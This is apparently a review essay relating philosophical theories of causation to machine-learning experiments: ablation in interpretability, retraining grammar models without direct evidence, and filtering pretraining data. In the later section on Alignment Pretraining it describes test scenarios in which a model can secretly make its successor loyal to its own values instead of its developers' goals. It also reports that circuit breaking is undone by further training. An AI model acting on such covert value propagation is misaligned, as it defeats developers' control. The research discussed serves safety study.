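
The tests that handle pre-emption still give different results for the simultaneous stones. Wright discusses a 1904 court case in which twenty-six mill owners discharged waste into a creek and the smell ruined a property downstream. Each owner's share was too small to do the damage alone, and removing any one share would presumably have changed nothing. The court held: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

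Wright thinks each owner contributed. If it took, say, 20 shares to ruin the property, each share was a necessary part of a set made up of it and 19 others. Similarly, one web page among thousands on the same subject may contribute to a model's behaviour even if removing it alone has no detectable effect.

The dispute is harder when the causes contribute unequally. In Dyrkolbotn (2017), *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, Jane isn't part of the cause, because Bob would have survived if Julie alone had withheld her dose. But if Julie could only have given a whole dose or half of one, Bob would have survived only if both women had acted differently, so Jane becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's status should not depend on an option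 that Julie didn't take. The same problem can arise in a network, where a component's apparent importance may depend on whether researchers replace its activation with zero or with an average.

Dyrkolbotn says that the NESS test also fails to count Jane as a cause, but Wright's version does count her. Julie gave *at least* half a dose, and a set of conditions that includes only this fact about Julie needs Jane's half in order to be lethal.

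Strevens suggests that people hesitate over such cases because a sufficient set, stripped of every unnecessary detail, may include only the fact that some stone hit the bottle hard enough. Both stones fit that description, so it doesn't single out either throw. On all these views, however, the same things would happen if either throw or both were missing, so an experimenter can report those results without deciding which throws count as causes.

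### Mueller's argument about neural networks

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that overdetermination and pre-emption bias interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work inside. Researchers often change one component's activation, measure the effect on the output, and keep the components with large effects. Mueller thinks this procedure systematically misses redundant causes.

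He describes two neurons that both excite a third, whose response levels off. To put invented numbers on this, let the third neuron's activation be

1 / (1 + e^−(x₁ + x₂ − 4))

and let each of the first two contribute 8. The activation is then almost exactly 1. Removing one contribution lowers it to 0.98, and removing both lowers it to 0.02. Someone who tested the neurons separately would find two effects of about 0.02, when together they account for 0.98.

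The first two neurons might respond to different things, one to geographical terms and the other to political ones, while the third helps predict the names of countries. On a narrow set of test questions, the first two could look interchangeable, which is one reason Mueller recommends varied inputs.

As evidence that redundancy is common, he points out that developers can often prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. This shows that networks have spare capacity, but not that two sufficient causes of a particular answer are active at the same time.

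Pre-emption is easier to find. Mueller's examples include backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when others stop working. He says simple ablation would reveal the original component but miss its backup until the original is gone. That is true if the backup compensates for only part of the loss. If it compensates for all of it, as Billy's stone does, removing the original doesn't change the final output, and the test misses both components.

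Mueller also argues that dependence is usually not transitive inside networks. A neuron A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A has little effect on the output because A also affects it by other routes. Dependence would be transitive if A could put B into each of its possible states and every path from A to the output passed through B, but individual neurons rarely meet these conditions.

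Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had traced how it continues numbered lists, and their diagram included a feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) that promotes the next item in a sequence. The diagram didn't show where this feature came from, because they had kept only features that affected the final prediction. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, he found a chain leading to it, from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. He also found features that respond to citations, which may reflect the test texts more than counting. Keeping every local dependence would make such a diagram too large to understand.

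### Missed causes and graded effects

One reply Mueller considers is that missing some causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. He answers that the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, testing components one at a time will miss those kinds in particular. Mueller doesn't show that this happens, but the possibility is serious for anyone trying to establish that a model lacks some mechanism. It matters less to someone who only wants to know which single components can safely be deleted.

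The second reply is that the stone-throwing story is all or nothing, while effects in networks come in degrees, so careful measurement should still detect the effect of a partly redundant neuron. In the invented example, there is an effect to detect, but it is tiny. A third input that contributed only 1 to another, unsaturated neuron could easily look more important than either of the two inputs that contribute 8.

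Researchers also tend to turn the measurements back into yes-or-no answers. A circuit is the set of components and connections that together carry out a task. To draw one, researchers usually choose a cut-off and leave out everything whose measured effect falls below it. With a cut-off of 0.05, both neurons in the example would be left out, although removing them together would almost silence the neuron they feed. Lowering the cut-off would restore them, but would also add many components that matter very little.

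The second reply still has some force, and Mueller concedes much of it. He writes that when several components in a network promote the same result, their effects often add up, and single removals can then find each of them. He also acknowledges that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model when he was writing. Researchers had found pre-emption and plenty of redundancy, but no group of components that clearly behaved like the two stones striking together.

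### Later evidence from language models

*Representation in large language models* (2025) seems to disagree, since it describes overdetermination as ubiquitous in neural networks. But it uses "overdetermination" interchangeably with "redundancy", and Mueller was careful not to equate the two.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that take two steps to answer. One question goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which often made the model prefer "Simba". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could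 each change it alone.

This shows that there are several ways to *disrupt* the normal answer, so it resembles the two stones only superficially. If altering either of two separate subsets is enough to lose "Scar", the normal answer seems to need both subsets unaltered, as a recipe needs each of its ingredients. Even this reading is uncertain, because the replacements also push the model towards "Simba". The combined effects were generally somewhat smaller than the sum of the single ones. Overdetermination of the normal answer would make them larger than the sum, as in the invented example, where removing both neurons does far more than the two single removals would suggest. But Yavuz chose the neurons for their individual effects, measured or estimated, so he would probably have passed over any that masked each other's effects.

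Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including one in which no single connection was essential. This is closer to a case of several sufficient sets, although different circuits can still share essential parts.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports the pattern expected from overdetermination in a language model with a specially designed layer. Disabling a single unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of prediction error. Disabling a whole block of units did more damage than the sum of the effects of disabling each one separately. The paper attributes this to each feature being spread across many units, and calls it "redundancy, not irrelevance". Some units may still have become more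 active only after others stopped, which would be pre-emption. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that either of two components is enough without the other, that losing both destroys the behaviour, and that neither changes what it does when the other is gone.

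## Retraining without the direct evidence for a skill: experiments on grammar

For most skills, retraining a model for each combination of removed sources takes too much computation, or nobody knows which documents to remove. Neither is much of a problem for grammar. Models with about 100 million parameters can learn a good deal of English grammar from 100 million words, and training one takes about a day on a single graphics processor. Grammatical constructions also have a recognisable form, so software that labels each word's role in its sentence can find most of the relevant examples by rule.

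Researchers measure the skill with minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. This pair comes from BLiMP, a public collection covering 67 types of contrast:

- Craig explored that grocery store.
- Craig explored that grocery stores.

A model gets the pair right if it gives the first sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

Training sentences that contain a construction are direct evidence for it, and other sentences that may help a model learn it are indirect evidence. In filtered-corpus training, researchers delete the direct evidence, train a model from scratch on what is left, and test whether it has learned the construction. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues did this in 2024 for 15 grammatical phenomena, one at a time, using about 83 million words of Wikipedia. Dai, Zhou and colleagues, who later reused the same filters,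 report in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) that the models could still learn without the direct evidence and that their performance generally fell only modestly.

If a model still learns a skill when retrained without the direct evidence for it, the remaining text must contain, in Mackie's terms, a sufficient set for that skill, given that network and training procedure. The direct evidence was therefore not necessary, although it may still have contributed.

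This reasoning only works if the filter caught all the direct evidence. Patil and colleagues preferred broad filters, which also removed some sentences that weren't direct evidence, but for a few phenomena they removed the construction only when it contained words from the test. For example, their filter for *this* and *these* checks a list of 450 nouns that doesn't include *products*, so a sentence with "those products" stays in the corpus and counts as indirect evidence. A model that keeps a skill after such filtering may have learned the same construction from other nouns.

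### A beautiful five days

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", even though *a* doesn't normally go with a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 examples of this construction in a corpus of 100 million tokens, or about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained 97-million-parameter models with and without these examples, using three random seeds for each version. They repeated some of the other text so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

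The test was harder than an ordinary minimal-pair test because a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Chance was one in sixteen, or 6.25%. Accuracy was about 70% with the examples in the training data and 47% without them, so most of the skill didn't depend on direct evidence.

Their search rule had found 17 of 18 examples in a hand-checked sample, so a few had probably stayed in the corpus. To test whether these could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald scrambled the word order in 300 of the known examples and left the others in place. If a few hundred leftover examples were enough for a model to learn the real construction, 300 scrambled ones should have been enough for it to learn the scrambled order, but they had almost no effect. In another experiment, they replaced every real example with a scrambled one. Models trained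 on this corpus scored about 43% on the real construction, which they had never seen, and only 37% on the scrambled one.

The model was therefore learning the construction from something else in the corpus, and Misra and Mahowald tested several candidates. They removed phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "six months is a long time", which also treat a plural measurement as a single thing. When the direct examples were missing too, this made the construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a much larger amount of text at random had a smaller effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which had also seemed a likely source, made almost no further difference.

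### Where the remaining evidence was not enough

Linguists care about such experiments partly because of the poverty of the stimulus argument. It holds that children hear too little evidence to choose the right grammatical rules from the many that fit what they hear, and so must be born with some knowledge of language. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four rules that often feature in this debate. They trained models on 10 to 50 million words of child-oriented text, either without the direct evidence or with it put back at its natural rate. The transformers' average accuracy over three seeds was:

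| Rule | 10M words, without | 10M words, with | 50M words, without | 50M words, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands (not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?") | 68.2% | 67.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Yes/no questions (which auxiliary verb moves to the front) | 55.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Binding (whom *herself* can refer to) | 52.8% | 53.4% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| *Wanna* (not "Who do you wanna laugh?") | 77.7% | 64.9% | 84.9% | 75.2% |

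Putting the direct evidence back had no consistent effect. For yes/no questions, the models learned very little with or without it, so removing it can't show that other sources are enough to learn the skill.

Yang and colleagues counted no direct evidence for the *wanna* rule in their corpus, so removing such evidence can't explain why the filtered models did better on it. They suggest that removing other kinds of question made *wanna* more prominent among those that remained. Chance may also have played a part, since results varied widely across the three seeds in some conditions.

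Whether the remaining text is enough also depends on the network. Trained on 50 million words with no direct evidence, transformers scored 65.1% on binding. On the same text, LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, scored 55.4%, and a model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 43.1%. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (Howitt, Nair and colleagues, 2024) also reports that an older recurrent network did not generalise across several constructions that link a word such as *what* to a gap later in the sentence, even though its Wikipedia training text was mostly grammatical.

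Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added evidence instead of removing it. They inserted sentences containing invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia, up to 100 times each, and tested what small models trained on this text had learned about those words. The models learned from sentences identical to the correct test sentences. When the inserted sentences had the same structure but different surrounding words, the models learned in only four of the seven phenomena. They mostly failed when the structure also differed, for example when they had to work out from "judges her work" that an invented name goes with *herself*.

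This result is compatible with the filtering studies because the task was different. Oba and colleagues' models had to learn a fact about one new word from a handful of sentences, while Patil and colleagues' models could use a whole corpus to learn a general rule. Oba and colleagues' invented words were also arbitrary symbols with no familiar endings. When they added a plural *-s*, accuracy at matching *this* or *these* to an invented noun rose from 47.0% to 80.5% before the models had seen any of the inserted sentences. The models had evidently learned a general rule from ordinary text but needed a cue to apply it to a new word.

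### Removing the indirect evidence

Filtering out the direct evidence shows that useful indirect evidence exists, but not which sentences provide it. Misra and Mahowald could test only the candidates they thought of. Dai and colleagues searched for the sentences without choosing candidates in advance, then retrained models with those sentences removed.

They began with five reference models of about 67 million parameters, trained on the same 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences in the same order. The models differed only in their initial random parameters. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, they used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's preferences would shift if a given training sentence were given more weight. They set aside the direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. Then they removed these sentences,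 retrained from the same initial parameters on the rest of the data in the same order, and tested the new model on minimal pairs not used to choose the sentences.

For comparison, they retrained other models without one of these groups:

- 60,000 random sentences, matched to the influential ones for length and average word frequency, and also containing no direct evidence
- the 60,000 sentences without direct evidence whose vocabulary best matched the test material
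- a random 60,000 of the direct-evidence sentences, for the five phenomena that had that many

Removing the influential indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random sentences for all 15 phenomena and all five initialisations. The extra drop, averaged over the initialisations, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

The team also ran a sign-flip test. For each of the five initialisations, they averaged the extra harm over the 15 phenomena, using a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right sentence. If it made no difference which group they removed, each average would be as likely to be negative as positive, and all five would be positive only once in 2⁵ = 32 times. All five were positive, which gives p = 1/32, or about 0.03. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with five models, however large the effect.

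In Mackie's terms, these sentences are at least a partial cause of the models' accuracy. The remaining sentences, which included the direct evidence, were not sufficient for the original level of skill. But the removed sentences were not necessary for the models to have some skill. Without them, accuracy stayed above 50% in ten of the 15 phenomena, and for subject-verb agreement in simple sentences it fell only to 89.9%.

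On the other five tests, accuracy ended below 50%. One of them checks whether a model prefers "Only Bill would ever complain" to the same sentence with *Even*, and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 42.0%. On another, which includes the sentence "It's herself who Karen criticized", it fell from 55.4% to 6.3%. A model that scores 6.3% nearly always prefers the ungrammatical sentence, so it isn't guessing. The remaining text must have pushed it towards the wrong answer, and the removed sentences had been counteracting that. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that most filtered-corpus studies investigate what helps a model to generalise and neglect what stops it from generalising.

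These large drops also tended to occur on phenomena that the reference models had learned poorly. Dai and colleagues caution that, in such cases, the removal may only have shifted preferences about the sentence templates in BLiMP.

### The comparison with direct evidence

For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, removing a random 60,000 of those sentences did less damage than removing the influential indirect ones:

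| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random sentences removed | Indirect evidence removed | Direct evidence removed | Approximate share of direct evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement in simple sentences | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 92.3% | 21% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 69.1% | 87% |
| Verb agreement across a phrase like "of lights" | 90.1% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 90.0% | 13% |
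| Quantifiers like "at least" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 71.3% | 34% |
| Passive verbs | 86.9% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 84.0% | 57% |

The team chose the indirect sentences for their estimated influence and the direct ones at random, and most of the direct evidence often stayed in the corpus, so this result doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more. When they removed most of the direct evidence for agreement across a relative clause, accuracy was 7.4 points lower than after the random removal.

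A sentence of direct evidence may well have more influence than a sentence of indirect evidence. Sentences with a relative clause of this type make up 2.8% of the corpus, but 15% of the 60,000 sentences with the highest estimated influence on that skill and 66% of the top 100. Indirect evidence still makes up most of the 60,000 because there is so much more of it in the corpus.

### What the pairing and the controls rule out

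Initial parameters can matter a lot at this scale. On the "herself who" test, the five reference models' scores had a standard deviation of 8.7 points, although all five trained on the same text. If the retrained models had started from new random parameters, an unlucky start could have looked like the effect of a removal. Dai and colleagues avoided this by comparing models with the same start and the same data order, at the same point in training.

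Paired runs still differ, because removing any sentences changes the later updates. Removing random sentences raised accuracy on agreement across a relative clause by 2.9 points and lowered it on the "herself who" test by 4.7 points. The matched random group shows how large these side effects are. It also controls for the smaller corpus and shorter training, which are the same for both groups, and for any tendency of influential sentences to be longer or use more common words.

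The vocabulary control checks whether the influential sentences mattered only because they shared words with the test. Removing the sentences with the most similar vocabulary usually did little harm. The main exception was a test of questions containing *ever*, where accuracy was about 10 points lower than after the random removal.

General damage to the models is also an unlikely explanation. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered it by 0.3.

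None of these controls can show that the removed sentences were indirect. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, and they inherited the word lists that let "those products" through. Still, many of the sentences seem to be related constructions. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supports the rule that a word like *themselves* must match its subject, but lacks the relative clause that the filter detects.

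### Alternatives or contributions

Direct and indirect evidence might each be enough when the other is missing, or each might add something. Removing them one at a time can't show which is true. Suppose a model scores 90% with both, 86% without the direct evidence and 80% without the indirect evidence. If their contributions add up, removing both should lower the score by 4 + 10 = 14 points, to 76%. If the model scored 55% without both, each kind of evidence must have been compensating for the loss of the other. If it scored 80%, the direct evidence would have been helping only when the indirect evidence was there too.

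That fourth result is missing for the 15 phenomena. Patil and colleagues removed the direct evidence. Dai and colleagues removed either influential indirect evidence or a sample of the direct evidence, but did not remove both kinds for any of their 270 retrained models. *Under the Influence* (2026), a larger study that removed up to 5.6 billion tokens, also notes that Dai and colleagues left the direct evidence in place while they looked for indirect evidence.

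Dai and colleagues' results do rule out the simplest version of the first view. If the direct evidence could fully replace the sentences they removed, accuracy would not have fallen. But partial replacement is still possible, and only the joint removal would show how much of it there was. At one run per phenomenon and initialisation, that would take 75 runs of about a day each, plus a random control of the same combined size. It would be better to compare how strongly the models prefer the right sentence than to compare accuracies, because a skill close to 100% or 0% has little room to move. (Experiments that test every combination in this way are called factorial designs.)

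Misra and Mahowald tested the construction in "a beautiful five days" with all four combinations of keeping or removing the direct examples and the related constructions. Removing the related constructions did much more harm when the direct examples were missing too. They describe the related constructions as having an "additive effect" alongside direct evidence, but a strictly additive effect would have been the same size in both cases. Their result fits better with the idea that each kind of evidence can partly replace the other. The replacement is only partial because removing some of the related constructions still lowered the models' scores when the direct examples were present.

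A study of word order comes close to a joint removal for a disposition. English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, trained small models with and without sentences of this kind. The correlation between relative length and the model's preferred order was −0.43 with them and −0.24 without them, where a negative value means the model prefers to put the shorter phrase first. More than half of the preference survived by that measure, but only about a quarter survived by a regression coefficient that also accounts for whether the phrases refer to living things.

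When Yao and colleagues kept these sentences but reversed the order in every one, the correlation was 0.03. The models had not learned the reversed preference, which suggests that the rest of the corpus favoured the original order and roughly cancelled out the effect of the reversed sentences.

They then removed all such sentences and also rearranged the phrases in the remaining text. When the order was random, they found no significant preference for putting short phrases first. When long phrases always came first and each phrase ended with its main word, the preference reversed. Without the direct evidence, then, the preference depended on word order in the rest of the language. But every model trained on rearranged text lacked the direct evidence, so the study can't show how much general word order matters when that evidence is present.

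## Retraining without data thought to cause harmful knowledge or behaviour

Developers sometimes filter training text to stop a model from learning something harmful. The logic is the same as in the grammar experiments, but training costs far more and it is harder to tell which text to remove.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models behave worse because they have read so much about AI systems behaving badly. Web text contains many such accounts, from science fiction to technical papers on deceptive AI. If a model learns from them how an AI is expected to act, warnings about bad behaviour may help cause it.

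The team compared models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens. For the filtered version, they used a blocklist of terms that mark a document for removal. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They replaced the removed text with random samples of the remaining text, so filtering did not reduce the amount of text any model was trained on.

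The test has 4,174 invented situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model must design its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values, which counts as the misaligned choice. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI risk, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before any post-training:

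| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus synthetic documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text. They described situations like those in the article questions, but none were written for the textbook questions.

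In this setup, the flagged text contributed to misaligned choices but was not necessary for them, because the filtered model still made them on 31% of the article questions. The flagged text was not enough to keep the rate at 45% either, since the model with added aligned examples was also trained on that text. In Mackie's terms, a shortage of aligned examples seems to be part of what produces the behaviour, as the missing sprinkler was for the fire.

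### One run per condition

The team did one training run per condition. The error bars cover eight versions of the prompt (four formats, each with the options in both orders), so they show how much results vary with the prompt, but not how much they would vary between training runs. A full run costs about $35,000, and the team say they couldn't afford to repeat runs with different random seeds. They cite other research suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds.

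The unfiltered model was also an imperfect match for the filtered one, because the team made it by applying their own midtraining to a pretrained model from an earlier project. Of all their models, it had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position. Every question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. This bias pulls the unfiltered model's score towards 50% and could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The model with added misaligned documents had less of this bias and still scored 40% on the textbook questions, although the added documents may have raised that figure.

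After both models went through the same post-training, the gap between them depended on the prompt. With only instructions on how to answer, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 35% of the article questions and the filtered model on 31%. When the prompt also said "You are an AI assistant", the rates were 41% and 31%. This second comparison is closer to the original test, which also told the model that it was an AI. On that comparison, post-training shrank the gap only from 14 points to 10. Tice and colleagues write that the gap "largely disappears after post-training", but they are describing models that were also trained on the synthetic aligned documents.

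### What the filter removed and what replaced it

Some terms on the blocklist flag a document by themselves, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, the names of AI companies, and general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". The search ignores capitalization, so an article about electrical transformers would presumably be flagged too. A second rule flags any document that contains both a word like "robot" and a negative word like "dangerous".

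The team designed the list to catch all 230 documents about harmful AI or similar beings in a hand-labelled sample, and accepted many false alarms to do so. Flagged documents included a news report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript in which the host mostly advertises a free course on networking. The filter removed favourable and neutral descriptions of AI as well as unfavourable ones, along with much writing about software, science and government.

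The comparison therefore measures the effect of removing all this material together. The drop may have come from removing stories about evil machines, technical writing about AI, or nearly all information about what an AI system is. Some evidence supports the last possibility. On a personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on undesirable traits such as Machiavellianism, and closer to what random answers would produce. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

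The replacement text is also part of the treatment. About 46.5 billion of the filtered model's 500 billion pretraining tokens were repeats that replaced the removed text. Repeating ordinary web pages seems unlikely to make a model better behaved, but it shifts the mixture towards subjects that the filter did not remove. To measure the effect of the repeats, researchers could remove a random 9.3% of the documents and replace them with repeats.

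Controls of this kind take much less compute in fine-tuning. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a tenth of the fine-tuning examples contained flattering business advice. Removing the examples that a forecasting method predicted to be harmful reduced the resulting misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another, while removing half of the examples at random didn't help. *Bergson* (2026) describes a similar check on a model fine-tuned on biology text. Removing the tokens that seemed to matter most raised the model's error on biology questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens.

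### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

To call the flagged text a contributor doesn't say how often it made the difference. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how to estimate this with two measures that Pearl had defined earlier:

- The **probability of necessity (PN)** is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.
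- The **probability of sufficiency (PS)** is the probability that the effect would have occurred with the cause, given that neither occurred.

Here, the cause is training on the unfiltered text and the effect is a misaligned choice. Let p₁ be the rate of misaligned choices with the cause (0.45 on the article questions) and p₀ the rate without it (0.31). Under two assumptions,

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.14 / 0.45 ≈ 0.31

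PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) = 0.14 / 0.69 ≈ 0.20

On the textbook questions, the same formulas give a PN of about 0.45 and a PS of about 0.23.

The first assumption is exogeneity, which means that the cases with the cause and the cases without it would have responded to it at the same rates. If this holds, the observed rates are those a fair experiment would give. The assumption is reasonable for the questions, because both models answered the same ones. But any accidental difference between the two runs counts as part of the cause.

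The second assumption is monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the effect. Here, the unfiltered text must not turn a misaligned choice into an aligned one on any question.

The cases here are 21,368 question-prompt pairs, with eight prompts for each of the 2,671 article questions. A PN of 0.31 means that on about 31% of the pairs where the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action, it would have chosen differently if it had been trained on the filtered text. The PN does not measure how likely the same effect would be to appear if both models were trained again.

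Without monotonicity, the two rates fit very different patterns. The table shows the extremes for 100 pairs:

| | Monotonicity holds | Opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned with or without the flagged text | 31 | 0 |
| Misaligned only with it | 14 | 45 |
| Misaligned only without it | 0 | 31 |
| Aligned with or without it | 55 | 24 |
| PN | 0.31 | 1 |
| PS | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Both columns give 45 misaligned choices with the text and 31 without it. So if monotonicity fails, PN can be anywhere from 0.31 to 1, and PS anywhere from 0.20 to 0.65.

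Monotonicity probably fails here. The filter also removed favourable descriptions of AI, and adding synthetic ones cut misaligned choices to 9%, so some of the removed text had probably been preventing misaligned choices. If so, 0.31 is too low an estimate of PN.

Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. Given exogeneity, an increase that large guarantees that the probability of necessity (PN) is above one half. The unfiltered text multiplied the rate of misaligned choices by only about 1.45, which gives a lower bound of 0.31 on PN, so PN could still be above one half.

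Researchers can put the same question to both models, whereas doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same time. Tice and colleagues have released the two models, so anyone could count how many answers change in each direction, without assuming monotonicity. Some of those changes would still come from chance differences between the two training runs, and separating them out would take more runs.

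### Filtering hazardous biology text

The unfiltered model in that study came from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered training data to remove knowledge rather than a tendency. The aim was to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The test questions cover related but harmless facts, which stand in for the dangerous ones.

The blocklist contained 6,178 scientific terms. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. In one test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, which is unsurprising given that it included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

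For another version, the team passed the documents flagged in the final stage to a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise the hazardous subject matter, and removed only 4.96%. They replaced these with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. These replacements match the removed documents better than random web pages do, so a general shortage of science is a less likely explanation for any drop in scores.

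The strictest filter lowered accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions from 43.0% to 35.4%. When the models judged each answer separately, without seeing the other options, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%. Chance is 25% on both tests. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 44.9% to 43.2%. The three other combinations of filters gave similar results on the biology questions, with 34.0% to 36.8% on multiple choice and 25.2% to 26.8% without the options. All four filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one on these questions, which is stronger evidence than a single pair of runs would give, though there was still only one unfiltered run.

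Multiple-choice options can give away the answer. Always picking the longest option would have scored 46% on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The filtered models still score above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because some clues survived this check, or because the models know enough to recognise an answer but not to produce one.

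### Absent knowledge and unexpressed knowledge

A model with a low score may have learned the facts but fail to use them, either because the test is unfamiliar or because later training suppressed them. O'Brien and colleagues ran several tests that help distinguish these cases.

First, they trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that matched the blocklist. The unfiltered model's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. If the filtered model had scored lower only because of the format, and not because it lacked the knowledge, this training should have closed the gap.

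They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject. Both kinds of model did poorly when asked the biology questions directly. The team then trained them further on general text unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores didn't improve, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Since the new text didn't contain the missing facts, circuit breaking had presumably left them in the model.

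Further training on relevant biology is harder to interpret because it supplies the missing facts, so if the score rises, the model could be recovering old knowledge or learning it for the first time. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards applied after pretraining. The faster the score rises, the more likely it is that the model already had the knowledge.

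Another question is whether a model can use knowledge that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. The filter had removed facts while leaving the models able to understand and apply them. Circuit breaking, by contrast, also interfered with using the supplied text, so the two methods have nearly opposite profiles:

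| Test | Filtered before training | Suppressed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | Low score | Low score |
| After further training on unrelated text | Still low | Recovers quickly |
| With the answer in the prompt | High score | Low score |

A rising score doesn't prove that a filtered model had hidden knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the models' scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach true facts, so the team suspect that exposure to biological vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions. They also point out that a more determined attempt to bring out the knowledge might find more than theirs did.

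### Later filtering studies

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a similar pattern for medical knowledge, used as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. After filtering, the largest models (1.8 billion parameters) scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine.

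They also compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. A page about hydroponic farming may mention salmonella in one sentence, but a document filter has to keep or discard the entire page. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced biology ability less than removing documents did. The strictest version put a placeholder in place of each removed token, which left a gap in the text instead of substituting another document.

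Both methods had more effect on larger models. A model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 as much computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal. For document removal, the figure was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford add that their filter detects text that contains medical knowledge, whereas the goal is to find any text that improves medical ability. The two overlap, but the grammar experiments showed that a model can also learn from indirect evidence, which such a filter would miss.

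Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how much of an ability remains when the relevant data is removed. They trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with and without proteins from viruses. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, measured as a rank correlation, rose by 0.196 with the full data and by 0.071 without viral proteins. About a third of the improvement therefore didn't depend on viral data. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for most of the accuracy lost by removing viral proteins.

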